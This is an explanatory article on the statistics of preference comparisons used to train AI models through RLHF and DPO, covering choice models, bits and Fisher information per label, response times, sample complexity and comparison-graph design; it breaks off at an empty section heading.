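# How much information preference comparisons carry: the statistical theory behind training AI models on human choices

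## What is preference data, and what is it being compared with?

Preference data are records of choices. A person compares two outputs from an AI model for the same prompt and says which is better, and developers use many such judgements to adjust the model. Researchers first used the method to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, then language models that summarise text, and since 2022 it has been a regular stage in making chat assistants. It raises the statistical question of how much information a choice provides compared with what the same person could have given instead, such as a score, a category or their own answer.

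*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes one such record from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

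The record holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. Zuma left office in 2018, so the participant may have chosen on accuracy, but a liking for full sentences or for the cautious advice at the end would have produced the same record. Labellers also work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The record also doesn't show how much better the second answer seemed. A comparison records only which output is better, while a graded comparison also records by how much, using words such as "slightly" or "much".

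### Two uses of the same choice

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the choice influences the model through a second neural network. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36.

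The comparisons went into a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number r(x, y). To make one, engineers take a language model, remove the last layer, which predicts words, and put in its place a layer with one numerical output. Training then minimises, over all the comparisons,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

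Suppose the network gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 1 and the Zuma answer a score of 0. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push harder to reverse their order. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

In the last stage the policy, meaning the AI model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs for each prompt, produces new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation shifts the policy towards high scores while a penalty holds it near its starting point, the reference policy:

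maximise (average reward) − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference policy).

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the labellers' choices could affect the policy only through the fitted reward model.

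Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same penalised objective, whose best policy has a known form:

π*(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

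r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) can't be computed in practice because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the loss uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves the reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward, and a developer can minimise this loss directly over the policy. In the South African case, each training step raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and lowers that of the Zuma answer. The step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the two in the wrong order.

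RLHF and DPO use the same preference data and usually make the same assumption about how people choose. They can still produce different policies when the reward model or the policy is too inflexible to fit the choices, or when there is little data.

### The yardsticks

A labelled example is an input paired with a target, which can be a rating, a class label or a demonstration. A rating is a number given to one output on its own. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rate overall quality from 1 to 7; a labeller might give the Ramaphosa answer a 6 and the Zuma answer a 1. A class label puts an output into a category. The same team collected yes-or-no labels for whether an output made up facts, failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. A demonstration is an output that somebody writes or selects for the model to imitate, such as a good answer to the South African prompt.

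InstructGPT used all of these. Demonstrations and comparisons were used to train the model, while ratings and yes-or-no labels were used to evaluate it, so the project did not test them against each other on equal terms. Such tests are rare. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) observe in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that developers train reward models either on comparisons or by regression on ratings, and that the two methods need data in incompatible formats. No public dataset had matched sets of both, so the team had to collect comparisons for outputs that already had ratings. Demonstrations are even harder to match with other kinds of data, because writing a good answer is a different task from judging one.

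### A model of the choice

People who see the same pair often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Any theory of what comparisons can teach therefore needs an account of the noise, and nearly all of it starts from one equation:

P(A chosen over B) = F( reward of A − reward of B ).

The reward is an unobserved number that represents how good an output is, and the reward gap is the difference between two outputs' rewards. The link function F turns this gap into a probability. It rises with the gap and satisfies F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so equal rewards give even odds and the order of presentation makes no difference.

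Most work uses one of two link functions. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is the σ in the losses above. The Thurstone model assumes that a judge perceives the reward gap plus a Gaussian error and reports only whether the sum is positive. This gives F(t) = Φ(t/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the error.

| Reward gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, s = 1 | Thurstone, s = 1.7 |
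|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 84.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 97.7% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.997% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | nearly 100% | 99.98% |

The middle columns differ mostly because the two models use different units. With the Thurstone error stretched to 1.7, the models agree to within one percentage point at every gap in the table. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. But they still differ in the tails. At a gap of 6, the worse output wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 4,800 under the stretched Thurstone model, and some results on sample size depend heavily on these rare upsets.

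If every pair were equally hard and labellers chose independently, 72.6 per cent agreement would mean that each labeller picks the better output about 84 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6 between the two outputs' Bradley-Terry scores. Real pairs vary a great deal in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Assuming a link function greatly reduces the data needed. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, and without a model, each pair's probability must be estimated separately. A link function lets nine numbers determine all 45 probabilities, because each output has a single reward and only the differences between rewards matter. However, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of rewards can fit choices that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

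Both models are far older than language models. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his in 1927 to explain how people compare things such as the weights of objects. The logistic version first appeared in work on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, which Hamilton and colleagues date to 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it was named after them. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever other options are on offer. Odds therefore multiply under the Bradley-Terry model. If people choose A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1. The Thurstone model gives about 6.4 to 1, a difference so small that it would take a lot of data to tell the two models apart.

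### What it means to need a given number of observations

If a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, we can estimate p by tossing it n times and taking the fraction of heads. The typical error (the standard deviation) of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest for a fair coin, at 1/(2√n). For a fair coin, a typical error of 0.05 therefore requires 100 tosses, and 0.01 requires 2,500. The number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy is called the sample complexity. When many people judge the same pair of outputs, each judgment is like a toss of such a coin, with p = F(reward gap).

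No estimator that is right on average can match the precision of the fraction of heads with fewer tosses. This follows from the Cramér-Rao bound, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* states in its course slides. Under the bound, the variance of such an estimator is at least one divided by the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the observations distinguish nearby values of an unknown number. For n tosses, this minimum is p(1 − p)/n, which is exactly the variance of the fraction of heads.

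That leaves out methods that are not right on average. Someone who ignores the tosses and always answers "one half" makes no error when the coin is fair. To rule out such lucky guesses, theorists judge a method by its error on the coin where that error is largest. The minimax rate is how fast the best possible method's worst-case error shrinks as data grow.

A lower bound is a proof that no method can do better than a stated error or sample size. The usual proof reduces estimation to guessing between possibilities. Suppose a coin has either p = 0.49 or p = 0.51. Any method that always estimated p to within less than 0.01 could tell which. After 100 tosses, the expected counts are 49 and 51 heads, each with a standard deviation of about 5, and even the best rule for guessing which coin it was fails about 42 per cent of the time. The failure rate falls to 16 per cent after 2,500 tosses and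 about 2 per cent after 10,000. No estimator can therefore be reliably that accurate until there are enough tosses to tell the coins apart. Repeating the argument with coins closer together shows that halving the error always takes about four times as many tosses, so the minimax rate for the coin is 1/√n, or 1/n for squared error.

The proofs for comparisons work the same way but use more candidates. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) construct a large collection of possible reward lists. The lists differ enough that confusing two of them counts as a real error, but they produce such similar choices that no method can reliably pick the true one. This gives a lower bound on the error. Analysing one particular method gives an upper bound, and the rate is known where the two bounds match up to a constant factor.

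A different method can improve the constant, though not the rate. For the coin, the best worst-case method adds √n/2 imaginary heads and √n/2 imaginary tails before taking the fraction of heads. At 100 tosses, this cuts the worst typical error from 0.05 to about 0.045. That gain hardly matters, but a constant of ten would matter a great deal to anyone paying for labels, and a statement about rates alone would not reveal it.

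"Sample efficiency" also depends on whether accuracy is measured per label, per minute of human time or per unit of cost, and the answers can differ. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, online workers judged advertising tag-lines either by rating them or by comparing them. Choices the team inferred from the ratings disagreed with one another 42 per cent of the time, and direct comparisons did so 44 per cent of the time. Ratings therefore did very slightly better per label, though the difference is too small to rely on. But the median worker took 342 seconds on the rating task and 251 on the comparison task.

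When a labeller at OpenAI ranked nine outputs, the dataset gained 36 comparisons, but the eight between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled such comparisons into one pool as though they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Most of the theory assumes independent comparisons, and 36 from one ranking carry less information than 36 from separate judgements.

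Cost depends above all on who the labeller is, and the labeller may be another AI model. Liu and colleagues describe how developers ask a capable language model to choose between two outputs, sometimes with a list of written principles to apply, and then train on its choices as if a person had made them. This is far cheaper, and the equations stay the same, but the probability on the left-hand side now describes the judging model's choices. Collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to that model's preferences but doesn't remove any systematic difference between them and human preferences.

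## How much can one comparison tell?

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit, the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. It carries a full bit only if the developer has no idea beforehand which output is better and the labeller is never wrong. If a reward model correctly gives one output a 90 per cent chance of being better, the label can add no more than 0.47 bits, because it usually confirms the prediction. Labellers' mistakes reduce this amount further.

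### From accuracy to bits

Suppose either output is equally likely to be the better one, and the labeller picks correctly with probability q. The uncertainty left after the label is the binary entropy

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The mutual information between the label and the true order is the average amount by which the label reduces uncertainty about that order. It equals 1 − H(q) bits, where q is the probability that the label is right and H is the binary entropy. If a label is right 75 per cent of the time, H(0.75) is 0.81 and the label carries about 0.19 bits. At 90 per cent accuracy it carries 0.53 bits, and at 60 per cent only 0.03. Near chance the amount is roughly 2.9 × (q − ½)², so halving a labeller's advantage over chance cuts the information to about a quarter.

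Preferences come without an answer key, so researchers usually report how often two people agree rather than how often they are right. Two labellers who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate a is therefore q² + (1 − q)², which gives

q = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1)).

For InstructGPT's labellers, who agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, this gives the 84 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier and about 0.36 bits per label. Other projects report similar agreement rates. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 sampled pairs, and contrasts this with a range of 60 to 75 per cent. By the same formula, that range corresponds to 0.15 to 0.40 bits per label, and 80 per cent to 0.49.

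People also disagree with themselves. In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6 per cent), less than one standard error above a coin toss. The two-way formula fits only loosely here because participants could also answer "about the same", but under it 68 per cent agreement would correspond to 80 per cent accuracy and 0.28 bits.

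The conversion depends on the labellers' errors being independent. Two people who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, whatever its quality. *TaP* also reports that language models used as annotators agree with one another more than 90 per cent of the time. The formula would put each model's accuracy at about 95 per cent and the information in each label at 0.70 bits. But models with similar training may well make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. Differences in taste make the estimate too low. If one labeller likes short answers and another likes long ones, both may report their preferences perfectly, yet the formula counts their disagreement as error.

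The information in a label also depends on whether all pairs are equally hard. Suppose that 45 per cent of pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and that people guess at random on the rest. Agreement is still about 73 per cent, but average accuracy falls from 84 per cent to 73. A developer who could tell the clear pairs from the others would get 0.45 bits per label on average, and one who couldn't would get 0.15. The figure of 0.36 is therefore a rough midpoint rather than a measurement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that real annotations vary in this way, from stable preferences to answers with no underlying preference, and that the field has no tools yet for telling where a given annotation falls.

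### How much a label reveals about the size of the gap

A reward model also has to estimate how much better one output is than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label carries about this reward gap has a simple formula.

Write Δ for the gap between outputs A and B, and p = σ(Δ) for the probability that the labeller picks A. Let C be 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is C log p + (1 − C) log(1 − p). The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so differentiating with respect to Δ leaves C − p, the label minus its expected value. Fisher information is the variance of this derivative:

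I(Δ) = p(1 − p).

With n independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The last column below shows the n needed for a standard error of 0.2.

| Probability of choosing A | Reward gap | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about the gap | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.189 | 0.1875 | 133 |
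| 90% | 2.2 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

As the gap between two outputs widens, a label becomes stronger evidence of which one is better but weaker evidence of how much better it is. When A wins 99 times in 100, the gap has to be estimated from B's rare wins. B wins about 25 times in 2,525 labels, and a count of 25 has a typical error of 5, or one fifth, which produces the error of 0.2 in the estimated gap. With only 100 labels, there is a 37 per cent chance that B never wins, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite. For large gaps, each additional unit of reward multiplies the number of labels needed for the same precision by about 2.7.

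These figures are for one pair. For a whole set of outputs, the total also depends on which pairs people compare.

### Even splits that carry no information

An even split between labellers isn't enough to make a pair worth labelling, though the table might seem to suggest it is. Stanford's course slides measure the value of a question by the entropy of the label minus the average entropy that would remain if the rewards were known. The first is high when the developer can't predict the answer, and the second is low when the labeller can give a clear one. A useful question needs both. If a labeller compares an output with itself, the labels split 50–50 and have a full bit of entropy, but the developer learns nothing because the two rewards are equal by construction.

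Inattention can produce the same split on pairs that differ a great deal. Xing (2026), in the preprint *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing A as

η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the gap the labeller would perceive after careful thought. The attention factor β, which is zero or positive, multiplies this gap, and η is a default such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. The idea comes from the economics of "rational inattention", in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of examining the evidence. When examining the evidence takes more effort, β is smaller. Xing presents the equation as a simplified model motivated by this theory, not derived from it.

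Multiplying the gap by β multiplies the derivative above by β, so the Fisher information becomes β²q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing A under this model. It can't exceed β²/4. A standard error of 0.2 therefore takes at least 10,000 labels from a labeller with β = 0.1, compared with at least 100 from a labeller with β = 1.

Xing's Proposition 4 separates the randomness of a label from the information it carries. If β and η are both zero, the label is a fair coin toss: its entropy is one bit and its mutual information with the gap is zero. For small β, the mutual information is approximately

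½ σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) β² Var(Δ)

in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. With β = 0.1, no default and gaps whose variance is 1, this comes to 0.0018 bits, although the entropy of the label is still almost exactly one bit.

A nearly even split has two possible explanations. A gap of 0.2 with β = 1 gives a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better output, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 0.1. In the first case, the outputs are close. In the second, the labeller has missed something, perhaps because they see two plausible names and don't know which one is the South African president. The Bradley-Terry model treats both pairs as close.

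Proposition 5 puts this ambiguity in terms of Fisher information. With two unknowns, the information is a matrix:

| q(1 − q) × | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | β² | βΔ |
| β | βΔ | Δ² |

The matrix's determinant, β²Δ² − (βΔ)², is always zero. The matrix has rank one, so the labels give information about only one combination of the two unknowns, their product βΔ. If Δ rises by one per cent and β falls by one per cent, the probability of each choice hardly changes. Collecting n labels on the same pair multiplies every entry by n, so the determinant remains zero.

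This does no harm when β is the same for every pair, because it then only changes the unit of reward. It becomes a problem when people attend closely to some pairs and barely to others. If each pair can have its own β and η, the model can fit any set of choice probabilities, so we can't tell from choices alone whether the model is right. Testing the model requires data in which the true gap is known.

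### An experiment with known gaps

Xing found such data in an experiment by Gabriela Tavares, Pietro Perona and Antonio Rangel. Twenty-five people saw pairs of rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle, making 31,854 comparisons in all. The gap ran from −3 to 3 steps and did not depend on anyone's opinion, because the experimenters set the angles. They also recorded response times and eye movements.

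Sensitivity varied widely between people. The slope of the curve from gap to choice, which corresponds to β, was 1.14 for the whole group and ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 for individuals. On a one-step gap, the logistic curve gives the least sensitive person a 61 per cent chance of choosing correctly and the most sensitive 94 per cent. A label from the most sensitive person then has about nine times as much Fisher information about the gap. At three steps, the least sensitive person's label has more information, because the most sensitive person almost never errs and the size of the gap is estimated from how often errors occur.

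A single label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

The 0.0001 figure is near zero because either bar was equally likely to be the better one, which makes a single choice of the left bar about as likely at any size of gap. Once the better bar is known, a label does carry information about the size of the gap, because errors are more common when the gap is small. With the group's slope, and gaps of one, two and three steps equally common, a label then carries about 0.05 bits, slightly more than the response times provided. The stronger argument for response times is that they come from outside the choice itself, so they may help where more labels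 only improve the estimate of βΔ.

Xing notes that the task was perceptual and that response time depends on difficulty, so the result does not show what would happen when people judge AI outputs. The experiment also did not involve hidden flaws, since everything needed for the right answer was on the screen.

### Using response times

Several recent methods combine choices with response times. Most of them use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap Δ, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses A when the total reaches a and B when it reaches −a, so a larger a means a more cautious person. This gives

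P(A chosen) = σ(2aΔ) and average time = (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ),

with an average time of a² when the gap is zero. The choice probabilities are those of the Bradley-Terry model. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals Δ/a. Consistent, fast choices therefore indicate a large gap.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) built an estimator on this relation and derived its variance. For a single pair with a = 1, their formulas give the results below. The information figures are on a different scale from those in the earlier table because the log-odds here are twice the gap.

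| Gap | Better output chosen | Average time | Information, choice only | Information, choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.071 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.0013 | 0.25 |

As the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the average response time halves. At a gap of 4, a method that uses only choices would need nearly 190 times as many labels to match the precision of one that also uses response times. At a tie, response times add nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found the same pattern with a simpler estimator in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, where response times helped when preferences were strong but made little difference when they were weak.

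The advantage is large in theory, but it depends on people behaving as the drift-diffusion model assumes. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on images from a real preference dataset, but they used that model to simulate both the choices and the response times, so the test could not show whether people behave that way.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) fitted a model to 100 choices per person and the time each choice took. The model predicted another 40 choices per person with an average error rate of 6 per cent, which was lower than that of a model fitted to choices alone.

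That method takes the threshold as given. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate it as well. Choices alone determine only the product of threshold and gap, much as with βΔ. But the proportion of very fast responses depends on how far away the threshold is, so response times can separate the two, provided that everyone uses the same threshold. On the same kind of payment data, with 5,000 observations, their estimate of the average person's preferences pointed within about 4 degrees of the target direction, while the choice-only estimate levelled off at 6 or 7 degrees. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that binary labels aren't enough, in general, for a model to adapt to a new group of people from a few examples, but that adding response times makes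 this possible.

Measuring response times doesn't necessarily solve the problem of hidden flaws. In the drift-diffusion model, response time depends on the evidence a person takes in. Someone who overlooks a false claim doesn't count it against the answer, and may take as long to choose as if the two answers were equally good. Response times can then improve the estimate of the gap in quality that the person perceives without revealing the actual gap.

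A more practical difficulty with text is that most of the recorded time is spent reading. The methods subtract a fixed allowance for taking in the options, which is reasonable for two bars on a screen but not for answers of very different lengths. Differences in reading time could easily hide the 0.8-second effect from the bar experiment. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked the mouse movements of people comparing two AI responses. Longer reading times were associated with lower agreement between annotators, as the theory would suggest, but rereading, which also takes time, was associated with higher agreement.

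In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested real response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' rewards when the choice was faster. With simulated times, the method needed only 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but it did poorly with the real ones. The researchers suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as explaining each choice, may have obscured the link between response time and strength of preference. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a much better measure of strength. Using it raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points and matched the Bradley-Terry model with about 30 per cent fewer pairs,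 though it requires several people to judge each pair.

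## How many comparisons are needed, and does it matter which pairs are compared?

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. Finding the better of two outputs may take three comparisons or several thousand, depending on how evenly people are split between them. Putting ten outputs in order takes at least 22, even if the labeller never makes a mistake. The number needed to estimate the outputs' rewards grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs, as long as the pairs link the outputs well. If the pairs are poorly chosen, many times more comparisons can be needed.

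### The better of two outputs

Suppose people choose the better output with probability σ(x), where x is the log-odds of a correct choice. A developer wants to name the better output and accepts a probability α of being wrong. Xing proves that every method then needs at least

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / ( x tanh(x/2) )

labels. The argument compares two possibilities: people favour A with log-odds x, or they favour B with log-odds x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labels in these two cases is x tanh(x/2) per label, and for n independent labels it is n times as large. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on any decision rule. The chance of error when A is better, plus the chance of error when B is better, is at least 1 − √(n × divergence per label / 2). Requiring both errors to be at most α and solving for n gives the bound.

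With a 55–45 split, x is 0.20 and the divergence is 0.020 per label, so reaching an error rate of 5 per cent takes at least 81 labels. A majority vote, the obvious method, needs about 270. The table gives both figures for other splits at the same error rate.

| How people split | Lower bound | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 2,025 | about 6,760 |
| 55–45 | 81 | about 270 |
| 60–40 | 20 | about 65 |
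| 75–25 | 3 | 9 |
| 90–10 | 1 | 3 |

A lower bound does not guarantee that the stated number of labels is enough. Here a majority vote needs about 270 labels, and this is the actual requirement because no rule that uses a fixed number of labels can beat a majority vote when the two possibilities mirror each other. The bound is too low because Pinsker's inequality is loose when the allowed error is small. Even for α = 0, the formula gives only 100 labels, although no finite number could make an error impossible.

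The bound does get the scaling right. When x is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. No fixed number of labels is therefore enough for every pair, since some pair will always be close enough to need more. In Xing's model, x is the reward gap multiplied by the labeller's attention, so a large gap that people hardly notice takes as many labels to detect as a small one.

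### Putting outputs in order

Ten outputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, and identifying one takes log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits. Since a comparison provides at most one bit, no method can guarantee the right order with fewer than 22 comparisons. A sorting procedure called merge insertion never needs more than 22 for ten items, so this minimum is achievable.

Merge insertion chooses each pair based on the earlier answers. A developer who has to choose the pairs in advance must include all 45, because if the list omits a pair and those two outputs turn out to be neighbours in the ranking, the other comparisons can't settle which is better. The difference grows quickly with the number of outputs. For 100 outputs, the information bound is 525 comparisons, while a complete list has 4,950.

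Noise increases the number of labels needed. If every label is right 75 per cent of the time, each carries 0.19 bits, and the bound for ten outputs rises to about 116 labels, or 109 if the developer accepts a wrong order one time in twenty. A crude way to reach that reliability is to repeat each of the 22 comparisons 29 times and take the majority, which uses 638 labels. Better methods exist. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) cites an algorithm by Braverman and Mossel that sorts N items using a number of noisy comparisons proportional to N log N. Sorting without noise also takes a number proportional to N log N, so noise of this kind affects only the constant.

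These figures assume that labellers are equally accurate on every pair, but in practice neighbours in a ranking are the hardest to compare. If labellers split 55–45 on neighbours, even someone who knew which outputs were neighbours would need about 270 labels for each of the nine pairs, or 2,430 in all, to reduce the chance of getting each pair the wrong way round to 5 per cent. Training a reward model doesn't require a complete order, because the rewards only need to be roughly right.

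### Estimating the rewards

Suppose there are d outputs, each with its own unknown reward, and n comparisons. Shah and colleagues derive minimax rates for two measures of error, under a family of noise models that includes Bradley-Terry and Thurstone. The first measure is the squared error in the estimated reward gap between two compared outputs, averaged over the comparisons in the data. The best possible method reduces this to the order of d/n. The second is the sum of the squared errors of all d rewards, and its best possible rate is d²/n, or d/n per reward. To keep the accuracy of each reward fixed, a developer therefore needs a number of comparisons proportional to d, although the number of pairs grows as d².

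A special case shows what this means in practice. If the rewards are nearly equal, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the estimated gap between any two outputs has a variance of about 4(d − 1)/n. A standard error of 0.2 then takes

n = 100(d − 1)

comparisons. For two outputs this is the 100 labels of the earlier table. For ten outputs it is 900, or 20 per pair, whereas estimating the 45 gaps separately would take 4,500. The saving comes from indirect evidence, since comparisons of A with C and of C with B also bear on the gap between A and B. When rewards lie further apart the constant grows, sometimes enormously, as the section on noise will show.

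### The proof that no method beats d/n

The lower bound uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory about guessing which of many candidates is the true one.

Shah and colleagues begin with a large set of strings of 0s and 1s, each of length d, in which any two strings differ in at least 1% of places. A result from coding theory shows that such a set can have about e^(0.3d) members, or roughly 10^129 for a thousand outputs. They turn each string into a list of d rewards, scaled so that the squared distance between any two lists, averaged over the compared pairs, lies between 0.01δ² and δ², where δ is a number to be chosen later. This collection is called a packing because it fits as many candidates as possible into a small region while keeping them apart.

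Each label provides limited evidence for telling two lists apart. If their reward gaps for a pair differ by g, the divergence between the label distributions they predict for that pair is at most cg², where c depends on the link function and the reward range. Over n labels, the divergence between any two candidate lists is therefore at most cnδ².

Now pick one of the M candidates at random and generate labels from it. By Fano's inequality, the probability that any method names the wrong candidate is at least

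1 − (cnδ² + log 2) / log M.

Here log M is about 0.3d. If we set δ² = 0.01d/(cn), the numerator is only 0.01d + 0.7. With a thousand outputs the fraction is about 0.04, so every method picks the wrong candidate at least 96 per cent of the time. If an estimator's error were much smaller than the spacing between candidates, choosing the candidate nearest its estimate would identify the right one. No such estimator can therefore exist, and the worst-case squared error must be at least a constant times δ², which is proportional to d/n.

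Shah and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model, achieves this rate up to a constant. But the constant in the lower bound is tiny. With the values above, the bound is 0.00005 × d/(cn). For nearly equal rewards under Bradley-Terry, c is about 1 and maximum likelihood has an error of about 4d/n, which is about 80,000 times larger. The proof therefore establishes how the error scales with d and n, but it can't be used to set a labelling budget. The figure of 100(d − 1) comes instead from the variance of a particular estimator.

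### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a point for each output and a line for each pair that someone compared. If the graph has two unconnected parts, no number of comparisons within those parts can place the rewards in one relative to those in the other. If the graph is connected, the accuracy of the estimated rewards depends on how the points are connected.

Each shape in the table below has the same budget of 100(d − 1) comparisons, spread evenly over its lines. The middle columns show the standard error of the estimated gap for the worst-placed pair of outputs, calculated with the large-sample formula for nearly equal rewards. The last column gives the rates that Shah and colleagues derive for the total squared error.

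| Comparison graph | 10 outputs, 900 comparisons | 100 outputs, 9,900 comparisons | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every pair | 0.20 | 0.20 | d²/n |
| Star: one output against each of the others | 0.28 | 0.28 | d²/n |
| Barbell: two complete halves joined by one line | 0.41 | 1.03 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Path: a chain of neighbours | 0.60 | 1.99 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

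On a path, the gap between the two ends is the sum of all the gaps along the way, so the errors in those gaps add up too. In the barbell, the two halves contain so many pairs that the single line between them receives about four of the 9,900 comparisons, and the position of one half's fifty outputs relative to the other fifty must be estimated from those four. Both shapes are worse than the complete graph by a factor of at least order d.

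The star design, which compares every output with one reference output, works surprisingly well, with at most twice the variance of comparing every pair. This requires the reference to be close in quality to the other outputs, because lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of the gap.

A sparse graph can also avoid bottlenecks. In an expander, each output has only a few partners, but many lines connect any group of outputs to the rest. Shah and colleagues show that expanders also reach d²/n, and recommend them when few comparisons can be collected. Comparing every pair of a thousand outputs once would take 499,500 comparisons, while an expander with eight partners per output has only 4,000 pairs. Pairs drawn at random form a graph much like an expander once every output has appeared often enough, so random selection is a good design for avoiding bottlenecks.

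To test the theory on people, Shah and colleagues ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They recruited 140 workers for each experiment and randomly assigned each worker to one of five graphs. The tasks, which all had correct answers, involved the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. The complete graph gave the smallest errors and the path the largest, broadly as predicted.

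### From outputs to features

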